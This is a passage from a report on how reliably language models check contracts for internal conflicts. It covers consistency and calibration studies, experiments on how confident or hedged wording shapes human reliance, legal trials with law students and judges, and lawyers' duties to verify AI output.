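| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 93 | 70 (92%) | 6 | 5 |

When one of the four systems gave the same answer twelve times, that answer was still wrong in 8% to 20% of cases, even though an unchanging answer looks like one the model is sure of. JEV was the most consistent system, but its unchanging answers were the least accurate. Nearly half of the statements it always called contradictions were not contradictions, though with only 23 statements the true share could be quite different. Taking a majority vote among three answers raised or lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

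The order of the statements also affected the answers. On another 30 contracts, Zhang and colleagues asked for all 17 judgments, repeated the request unchanged, then repeated it with the statements shuffled.

| System | Labels changed by an identical repeat | Labels changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 4 of 510 | 8 of 510 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 29 |
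| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 83 |

The Qwen models gave identical answers to identical requests, so shuffling presumably caused all of their changes. Terra's answers changed nearly as often without shuffling, so the order may have had little effect on them. Each figure comes from a single repeat or a single shuffle, and another shuffle could give different numbers. The changes went in both directions. Shuffling changed 51 of Qwen3.5 9B's labels but lowered the number of right answers by only one, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the effect. A lawyer who runs a checklist once cannot tell which answers would change if the questions were in a different order.

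### JEV's probabilities

Zhang and colleagues scored only JEV's labels, so their results cannot show whether the contract judgments to which JEV assigns 90% probability are right 90% of the time. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) tested JEV's probabilities, but on 1,000 artificial puzzles designed to have answers they could calculate exactly. In one, a population has four groups of 67, 85, 9 and 79 members, and a sensor gives a certain reading for 50%, 90%, 100% and 50% of them, respectively. Multiplying each group's size by its percentage gives 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, which add up to 158.5. The first two add up to 110, so if the sensor gives that reading for a randomly chosen member, the probability that the member belongs to one of the first two groups is 110 / 158.5, or 69.4%.

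On one puzzle, JEV gave 84% when Chen and Li asked for the probability directly and 97% when they asked it to choose between the event and its opposite. They picked this puzzle after seeing the results, but such differences were common. The two ways of asking gave probabilities that were 19 points apart on average, and the average distance from the true probability was also about 19 points. If a user accepted answers with at least 90% probability and referred the rest to a person, the way of asking would have changed whether the answer was accepted in 33% of the puzzles. JEV may do better or worse on contracts, but a dedicated function for producing probabilities does not guarantee that they are calibrated.

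Neither Zhang nor any co-author lists TypeSafe AI as an employer. One lists the cloud company UCloud, two list the firm Quantell Capital alongside the University of Hong Kong, and the rest list only universities. Chen and Li call themselves independent researchers. Affiliations don't rule out other ties, such as funding, but neither paper's results are especially favorable to JEV. Eight of the nine language models were more accurate than JEV on contracts, and JEV failed the reliability standard that Chen and Li had set before testing it.

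### Calibration on ContractNLI and outside law

Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, measured calibration on ContractNLI, but only for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 29.8 points, compared with 13 for the model in the invented example above that was right 80% of the time at 95% confidence.

Jawad and Caragea then reduced the ECE to 4.6 points by testing how easily they could mislead the model. They asked each question again with a false hint, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. If the model changed its answer or its confidence shifted a lot, their program lowered the confidence in the original answer. The program learned how much to lower it from a small set of questions with known answers.

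The procedure does not change the answers, so the model misreads as many contracts as before. Jawad and Caragea also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and attaching 50% confidence to every answer would score 0.25. The adjustment improved the score from 0.310 to 0.233, a gain of 0.077. An average gap of 0.298 between confidence and accuracy adds at least 0.298², or 0.089, to the Brier score, so closing the gap can account for the whole gain. The adjusted confidence may therefore be no better than the original at helping a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the method raised AUROC by 4 to 10 points on four non-legal tests with another small model.

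Larger and newer models may need less correction. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models' confidence was a good guide to correctness on standard question sets, a result that John and colleagues contrast with their own. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured calibration on logical proofs. At the highest confidence level, about 95%, GPT-5.2's accuracy was within one percentage point of its confidence. The gap was 5 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 12 for Gemini 3.1. GPT-5.2's result fits the estimate from the Indian scenarios, where its most confident answers were right at least 90% of the time.

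Whether one text contradicts another can be a matter of opinion, even in ordinary language, whereas a proof is either valid or not. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) used 3,113 pairs of everyday sentences, each labelled by 100 people who judged whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither. Two older language classifiers were severely overconfident on these pairs. Recalibrating them against the majority's answer still left an ECE of 10 to 12 points, because that answer does not show how many people disagreed.

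Contract law has pairs like these too. The judges in the mortgage case disagreed about whether the booklet was inconsistent with the offer. A model that agreed with the Court of Appeal at 99% confidence would score full marks against an answer key, but a lawyer advising the bank before the appeal would have wanted a much lower confidence.

### From single answers to a whole document

If a model is justifiably 99.9% confident that each of the 1,770 pairs of provisions in the contract is consistent, and the pairs are independent, there is only a 17% chance that the whole contract is free of conflict. A model that gave clean verdicts on 1,000 such contracts with this confidence would miss an average of 1.77 conflicts per contract, or 1,770 in all.

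Calibration on pairs determines this total but not how the conflicts are spread among the contracts. The spread matters because one missed conflict makes a clean verdict false. If the conflicts are scattered at random, about 830 contracts contain at least one, and the same 17% of clean verdicts are right. If all of them are in 100 carelessly assembled contracts, 90% of the clean verdicts are right. Testing the model on individual pairs would give the same result in both cases.

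Models may also do worse on a whole document than a test of single questions suggests. Zhang and colleagues compared asking about all 17 statements at once with asking about each one separately, using 30 contracts that contained 48 contradictions.

| System | Recognised, all 17 statements together | Recognised, one statement at a time |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 39 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 39 |
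| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 16 | 28 |

Three of the five systems recognised noticeably more contradictions when given only one statement to consider. In a consistency check, a model may also skip some comparisons, and it has no confidence level to report for those.

About one in ten ContractNLI judgments is a contradiction, but conflicts are probably far rarer among the pairs of provisions in a contract. Precision falls when real conflicts are rare, so conflict reports that are right 90% of the time on a test set with many contradictions would be right less often on ordinary contracts.

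ContraVis's confidence scores run from 0 to 100 but are uncalibrated, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that the contradiction is real. The program's precision with linked paragraphs was 54%, so calibrated scores would have averaged about 54, or somewhat more if some of the reports counted as false were genuine. The scores might still help a lawyer decide which reports to read first, if higher-scored reports are more often right. But the program scores only the contradictions it lists, so if it listed none, the lawyer would have no score, even with calibration.

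To test whether a model's confidence in its clean verdicts is well calibrated, a tester would have to compare the confidence stated in many clean verdicts on whole documents with the share of those documents that really contain no conflict. A plot of this comparison is called a reliability curve. John, Zhang, Jawad, Sante and their colleagues did not produce one for clean verdicts, and ContractScrub and ContractEval do not include one either.

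Such a curve would need many documents, because each one supplies only one verdict. Among 100 clean verdicts given at 95% confidence, a calibrated model would be wrong about five times, but anything from one to nine errors would be unsurprising. A model that was right only 90% of the time would also make one to nine errors in 45% of such tests. The tester would need about 200 documents at that confidence level alone for an 80% chance of telling the two apart.

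The tester would also have to know which documents are free of conflicts, but the human reviewers in the test by He and colleagues missed more than half of the errors in the category that includes contradictory clauses. If every reviewer overlooked a conflict in a contract, the tester would wrongly count a clean verdict on that contract as correct, and the curve would make the model look more reliable than it is.

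## How confident wording changes what readers accept

A model's stated confidence affects a contract only if it changes what the reader does. A lawyer who reads "There are definitely no conflicts" may send the contract for signature, but one who reads "I think there are no conflicts" may review it again. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how people respond to confident and hedged wording. Some also tested whether confidence scores, explanations or making their own decision first helps people spot wrong answers.

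### How often strongly worded answers are wrong

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied certainty markers, phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely" that show how sure the speaker is. They gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin to GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. All three models date from 2024 and newer models have since replaced them, so the error rates are out of date. Models seldom use certainty markers unless asked, so the prompts included ten sample answers, half worded confidently and half worded with doubt.

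Three crowdworkers per language rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as weak ("I think"), 3 to 5 as moderate ("It is most likely") and 6 or 7 as strong ("I am 100% sure it is"). Each phrase was given the class that most raters chose. Raters often disagreed, mostly about whether a phrase was moderate or strong. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 (Mandarin) to 0.45 (English), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rathi and colleagues then trained classifiers on these ratings to sort the Llama models' answers.

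| Model | Strongly worded answers that were wrong, all languages | The same, English only | All answers that were wrong, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.22% | 11.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.15% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.04% | 38.0% | 40.6% |

Strong wording helps a reader only if strongly worded answers are wrong less often than the rest. That was true of GPT-4o, but the Llama models' strongly worded answers were wrong about as often as their answers overall. In German, the 8B model got 77% of its strongly worded answers wrong, which matched its overall error rate and was roughly what guessing among four options would produce.

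*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured the hedges that models add without being asked. Models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so three-quarters of the wrong answers had no warning. Using hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones gave an AUROC of 56%, only slightly better than chance.

In the invented test of 1,000 contracts, the model gave 840 clean verdicts, of which 30 were false. At these rates, it would hedge about 7 of the 30 false verdicts and 90 of the 810 correct ones. A lawyer who rechecked only the 97 hedged contracts would find at most 7 of the 30 missed conflicts, while rechecking 97 of the cleared contracts at random would turn up three or four. The hedges would help somewhat, but most of the faulty contracts would still go out for signature.

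### Reliance on strong wording

To measure how people respond to certainty markers, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Each question came with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's...", so participants had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

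| Language | Strongly worded openings relied on | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues use "overreliance risk" to mean the chance that a reader relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. They multiply the rate at which readers rely on such answers by the rate at which the answers are wrong, which assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. This is reasonable when readers see only the opening words, but readers who saw the whole answer would recognise some errors. The assumption may hold better when a model reports that a long contract is consistent, because that verdict contains little that a reader could recognise as wrong.

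The risk was 57% higher in Japanese than in English. More of the difference came from the model than from the readers. Strongly worded answers were wrong 32% more often in Japanese, and people relied on them 19% more often. The same bilingual people also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in any other language, but its readers gave the hedges less weight. French speakers relied least on strong wording, but they treated French and English markers much alike, so they were probably more cautious in general.

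People relied on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on strongly worded ones. The verdict "The agreement is internally consistent" is also a plain answer, so removing words like "definitely" from a model's verdicts might not reduce overreliance and could increase it.

### Effort and attitudes towards AI

If effort discourages checking, reliance could be higher in legal work than in the trivia experiment. Looking up a capital city takes seconds, but checking a verdict that a contract is consistent means reviewing the contract again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. The original paper shows that the extra effort also had a benefit.

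In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked American crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers labelled each figure "according to the AI", but had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Everyone checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the score, and four of those were wrong.

A randomly chosen half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. People who had to enter a value rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this gain disappeared after Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. In contract review, rejecting a correct verdict wastes time on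 an unnecessary second review, but missing a conflict may leave it in the signed contract.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had also answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. This pattern remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. However, attitudes cannot be assigned at random, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts may explain it.

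A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect on accuracy. Participants were also not noticeably more careful when the supposed AI's first three suggestions had all been wrong than when they had all been right.

The kind of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules printed below the table. Each of these rates may rest on only one or two tables. Catching errors in applying the rules is most like checking for conflicts, where a lawyer has to apply clause 12 before deciding whether paragraphs 3 and 7 conflict. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

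### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

Hedging can work well if the model hedges the answers that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which an instructor told a language model which puzzle piece to place. The instructor could not see the board and had to judge from the model's message whether it had chosen the right piece, which it had done only about 36% of the time. Each participant took the instructor's place and saw one version of the messages.

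| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A description of the piece helped because people could compare it with the instruction. Poelitz and colleagues then hedged the messages for about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. With these hedges, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves, not significantly more than people who could see the board. No real system could place hedges this well, because that requires knowing which moves are wrong.

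A more realistic version hedged whenever the model's reported uncertainty passed a threshold. In this experiment, that uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones, so the hedges were placed almost at random. When a correct move was hedged, 49% of people accepted it, compared with 87% of those who saw the same move without a hedge, but this comparison covers only 13 moves. None of the differences between this version and descriptions alone was statistically significant, so the experiment suggests, but doesn't establish, that badly placed hedges do harm.

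Rejecting correct answers does more harm when most answers are correct. In the puzzle task, people made the right choice on about 56% of moves with descriptions alone and 54% with the model's own hedges. If 90% of the moves had been correct and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, these figures would have been 75% and 59%. In the invented contract test, 96% of clean verdicts were right, so badly placed hedges would mostly make lawyers recheck sound contracts. Lawyers who kept finding nothing might start to ignore the hedges.

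The phrasing of a hedge also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether displaying a model's uncertainty helps people judge its answers. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before accepting or rejecting an answer. When no uncertainty was shown, they accepted 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones.

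| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the model | Accuracy | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 56% | 34% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 62% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Each step of the reasoning | 67% | 65% | 32% | 25% |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | no significant change | no significant change |

None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, and showing uncertainty for each step made them check outside sources less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display let people judge reliability without leaving the page. A contract checker that attached a score to every clause might discourage lawyers from opening the contract in the same way.

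The scores came from the model itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers whose scores were reliable. Better-calibrated scores might have helped more. But Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases that were hard for the machine.

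Explanations have had similar effects. The preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how detailed the machine's advice was and whether it came with an explanation in ordinary language. The advice was right 75% of the time. These changes affected how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. People who overrode the advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. In a 2023 experiment that Poelitz and colleagues describe, explanations made people accept more correct recommendations without rejecting more wrong ones.

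Experience with a system may influence people more than its stated confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people had observed in a model affected their acceptance of its answers more strongly than the model's stated confidence did, a result Poelitz and colleagues also recount. Lawyers seldom learn whether a verdict of no conflict was correct, because a missed conflict may stay hidden for years or never cause a dispute.

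### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A lawyer who reviews a contract before asking a model has an opinion to compare with the model's verdict. Recording this first opinion also helps researchers distinguish reliance from agreement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some people who agree with a machine would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers can therefore count how often people drop their first answer and adopt the machine's.

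*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the machine's. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching. For someone with a 50% chance of switching, one more point of confidence would correspond to a 37% chance. The analysis adjusted for whether each answer was right, so the link is not explained simply by confident people having better answers. People may have kept wrong first answers as well as right ones because they were confident in them. The researchers chose this analysis after running the study, and the sample was small, so the result needs confirmation.

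*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. In contract review, a lawyer and a model could each list conflicts without seeing the other's list, and the two lists could then be combined. This would keep a model's verdict of "no conflicts" from influencing the lawyer's search, but it would save none of the lawyer's time.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports another experiment in which people decided before seeing the AI's answer. Fifty-one high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an image classifier. In the assisted session, they entered a diagnosis, saw the classifier's result and could then change their answer. Judged by the images' public labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without help to 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist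 and two trainees then regraded the X-rays and found 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance. Because the students always decided first when they had the classifier's help, the experiment cannot separate the effect of deciding first from the effect of the help.

### Errors that the tool did not report

In most of these experiments, people judged an answer, whereas a lawyer who relies on a clean verdict accepts that there was nothing to find. The classifier in the knee experiment gave the medical equivalent of a false clean verdict when it called eight of the 25 arthritic knees healthy, going by the public labels. But Baltay and colleagues found that the direction of the students' overreliance depended on how the indeterminate X-rays were treated.

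The public labels could also hide overreliance. The panel found arthritis in five of the 25 knees publicly labeled healthy. If the classifier called one of those five healthy and a student agreed, the student's answer matched the public label but was wrong according to the panel.

In a prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students did worse with software that overlooked a dangerous drug than with no software. This remains the clearest case of people missing a real error after a tool failed to flag it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a related experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of planted factual errors, so omissions were not noticeably harder to spot. That may not hold for contracts, because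 a physician often knows what a message should include, while a lawyer has no list of the conflicts a contract might contain.

The physicians were experts, but most participants in the other experiments were crowdworkers or students, and few if any were lawyers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies that gave experts tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find it paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in. Lawyers who are responsible for a contract may therefore check more carefully than these participants. But checking a contract takes far more work than clicking a link, and people accepted about half of the wrong medical answers even with links on the screen.

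Better wording would also help less with a clean verdict than with a puzzle piece. The hedges in the puzzle experiment came with a description that people could compare with the instruction, but a clean verdict has no such description. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses legal AI, argues that only redoing the work can reveal an omission. A lawyer could use a well-placed hedge to decide which contracts to review again, but not which of the 1,770 pairs of provisions to look at.

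## How lawyers, law students and courts check machine output

Few people in those experiments had legal training, and none was checking a legal document. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) came closer to legal practice in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They built a program to help the Superior Court of Los Angeles County check debt claims, then tested it with 66 law students.

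### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When the person sued does not respond, a court can rule for the plaintiff without a trial, which is called a default judgment. Defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases filed in Los Angeles, so court staff are usually the only people looking for mistakes in the plaintiff's papers. They handle up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. A file averages about 55 pages and contains the complaint, the request for judgment and often sworn declarations with account records.

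The program checks seven requirements, most of which have several parts. For each part, it retrieves the relevant pages, and GPT-4.1 picks out passages that bear on it. The program then searches the original file for those passages and discards any it cannot find. GPT-4.1 then marks the part "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" based on the remaining passages and explains why, with links to the quoted text. Staff attorneys and judges would make the final decision.

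One requirement is close to a consistency check. The request for judgment must not ask for more than the complaint did, so a request for $4,600 would fail if the complaint asked for $4,000.

In the trial, the students had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each case. Worledge and colleagues chose at random who would see the program's recommendations. They report 204 case reviews with the recommendations and 204 without, but do not explain why the total is below the 792 expected if each student had reviewed 12 cases as planned. Students with the recommendations judged 93.6% of the requirements correctly and took about 37 seconds per requirement, compared with 88.3% and about 49 seconds for the others.

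The counts below follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that Worledge and colleagues report.

| Requirement | Defects | Missed without help | Missed with help | Wrongly rejected without help | Wrongly rejected with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
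| Balance owed | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Proof of agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 145 | 77 |

Students with help made 76 fewer errors, but wrongful rejections, the counterpart of false conflicts, accounted for 68 of the difference. Recall rose only from 75% to 84%, and students found six of the eight extra defects by comparing the request with the complaint. Worledge and colleagues warn that the change on this requirement reflects only one or two cases, which is possible if several students reviewed the same case. The website also marked as satisfied any requirement that a student had not reached after ten minutes, so students may never have looked at some of the defects they missed. This probably happened more often in the slower group.

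The program was about 93% accurate, so roughly 100 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong. The students evidently did not just copy its answers. They corrected most of the wrong recommendations but still made 91 errors, at least 35 or so of which must have come from overriding correct recommendations.

Some overreliance remained. On every or nearly every requirement, students accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that students without help had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues do not separate wrong "Satisfied" recommendations from wrong "Not Satisfied" ones. Accepting a wrong "Satisfied" meant missing a defect, and students with help missed 14 defects in all, so this happened at most 14 times. How often the program wrongly recommended "Satisfied" is unknown.

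A "Satisfied" result is also much easier to check than a clean verdict on a contract, which cites no passages. Most requirements are met if a certain fact appears in the file, so the program can quote the passage that states it. For example, if the program reports that the complaint gives the date of the last payment, it links to the sentence on page 2 with that date, and a student can confirm it in seconds.

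### Whether bad experiences teach people to check

The students in Los Angeles had been trained to check and knew that someone would mark their answers. John and colleagues, who devised the High-Confidence Error Rate, also asked 380 Indian law students what they do when unsupervised. Of these, 52.6% said they only sometimes verified a model's output. When asked about citations to cases that do not exist, 160 said a model had given them such citations repeatedly, 140 occasionally and 80 never. Students who had met fabricated citations repeatedly rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average for checking citations against the law reports, compared with 2.8 for those who never had.

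The survey does not show that being misled makes students more careful, because it measured both things at the same time. The cause could run the other way, since students who check citations are more likely to discover that one is fake. Suppose that models give every student five fabricated citations a year. A student who checks 80% of citations will almost certainly catch at least one. A student who checks 10% has a 59% chance of catching none, and would then truthfully report never having seen one. The two students would report different exposure even if exposure had no effect on checking habits.

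Other differences between the groups could also explain the gap. For example, final-year students may both use models more and have learned to check citations. John and colleagues used a convenience sample, recruiting whoever was available and willing, so the gap may be larger or smaller among Indian law students in general. The scores are self-reported, and 81.6% of the students knew that submitting fake cases can lead to punishment for contempt of court, which gives them a reason to claim good habits. John and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish a cause. Researchers could establish one with an experiment in which they give randomly chosen students a fabricated citation, reveal that it is fake, and record how many citations the students look up the following month.

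Even if bad experiences do make people more cautious, the effect may not extend to errors that people seldom discover. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries and wrong interpretations were harder to catch than false citations. One found, by reading the cited cases, that tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main American legal databases, had cited real cases for propositions the cases did not support. When a tool wrongly reports that a document has no inconsistencies, the lawyer has no cited case to check and may never discover the error.

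### Judges and risk scores

Evidence from judges gives less cause for concern. Judges in the United States see risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, when they decide on bail, sentences or parole. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on these scores and conclude that the available studies do not suggest that judges over-rely on them.

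The best evidence is a field trial with a sample of 1,891, the first to randomise whether judges received a risk assessment. Judges who received one followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without one. In Virginia, sentencing recommendations became less influential over time. In a laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the machine's.

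These results leave room for some overreliance. Judges agreed with 70% of the recommendations, perhaps because they deferred to them or perhaps because they would have made the same decisions anyway. Unchanged error rates could mean that good and bad influences cancelled out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and most of the studies are American. Still, several of the studies found that judges often overrode recommendations, which suggests that professionals do not simply follow a machine's output.

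A risk score, however, differs from a verdict on a document. It gives the probability of a future event, so it isn't proved wrong when a defendant with a 20% risk reoffends. "No conflicts" is already true or false when the model writes it. The judge also hears the case anyway, and so forms an independent opinion and may notice something the program has no record of, such as remorse. A lawyer who asks a model to check a contract instead of reading it has no independent opinion of the contract.

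Judges also have better reasons to override the scores. They may impose a sentence to deter others, whatever the defendant's risk of reoffending, and the scores are only moderately accurate. In a review of six instruments used before trial, the AUROC ranged from 64% to 73%, where 50% is no better than chance. Most of these instruments are simple statistical formulas that predate language models, and their scores do not come with arguments in fluent prose. The research on judges is therefore good evidence that responsibility and independent knowledge can keep people from deferring to a machine, but it is weak evidence of how lawyers behave when they have not read the contract.

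### Trials of legal work with language models

Several trials have tested language models on the kind of work junior lawyers do. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised one, in which law students completed realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The model made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly.

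*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a study led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, reports a second trial with newer tools. Students did six assignments using no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before answering. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students took part, and both tools improved quality on four of the six assignments. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% across five tasks. Students using Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations (invented facts or cases) in their work as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones.

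A tool can therefore improve the average quality of legal work while adding errors of a kind that get lawyers punished. But these errors are visible in the finished text. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes the six assignments as legal research tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether students would notice a conflict that a tool had overlooked.

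Another trial looked at when in the process people should use AI. According to Midwest Frontier AI, Schwarcz and three other University of Minnesota professors published the experiment, which involved about 100 law students, in April 2026. Students used AI to pull together legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz reported that those who used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it. The interview also covers the risks of using AI for revision, the stage closest to a final consistency check.

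How a tool presents its results can also matter. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting passages cut the students' reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone made them neither faster nor better. Highlights, like the links in the Los Angeles program, direct readers to the document, while a summary or a clean verdict gives them something to read instead of it.

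Nearly all of these participants were students. Worledge and colleagues also describe a 2025 test by Tan and colleagues in which four software intellectual property lawyers used a model to check compliance with dataset licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but Tan and colleagues did not measure the change in accuracy.

None of these trials gave practising lawyers a false clean verdict on a contract and counted how many noticed the error. To test this, a researcher could plant one contradiction in each contract and randomly attach either no verdict or the sentence "No conflicts found." In the test by He and colleagues, human reviewers found 44% of errors in the category that includes contradictory clauses. If a false clean verdict lowered that to 30%, about 180 contract reviews in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial would need somewhat more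 reviews if each lawyer reviewed several contracts.

### Duties to verify

In 2024 the American Bar Association, the largest association of lawyers in the United States, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. *From Process to Evidence* reports that, under the opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verify its output. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. They may verify less if earlier tests of the tool give a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", and they may draw on other people's expertise. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists similar guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina, so American lawyers can no longer easily claim that they did not know how such tools work.

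The allowance for earlier tests is less generous than it looks. Suppose a lawyer tries a model on ten contracts that each contain one known conflict, and it finds all ten. A model that misses 26% of conflicts would still find all ten about 5% of the time, so the test cannot rule out miss rates up to about that level with 95% confidence. The lawyer could rule out a miss rate of 5% only if the model found 59 conflicts in a row. The test contracts would also have to resemble the real ones in length and difficulty, and the lawyer would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

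Since June 2026, New York's courts have had a more specific rule that judges can choose to adopt. Where they do, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must review it carefully and make sure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the document certifies that they have done so, and courts can impose sanctions if the review was inadequate. The rule targets fabricated material in court filings, so it would not cover a conflict that a model missed in a supply contract, although the lawyer's general duty of competence would.

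Requiring lawyers to verify AI output does not ensure that they do it. *From Process to Evidence* describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi in which a lawyer filed documents with fabricated material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

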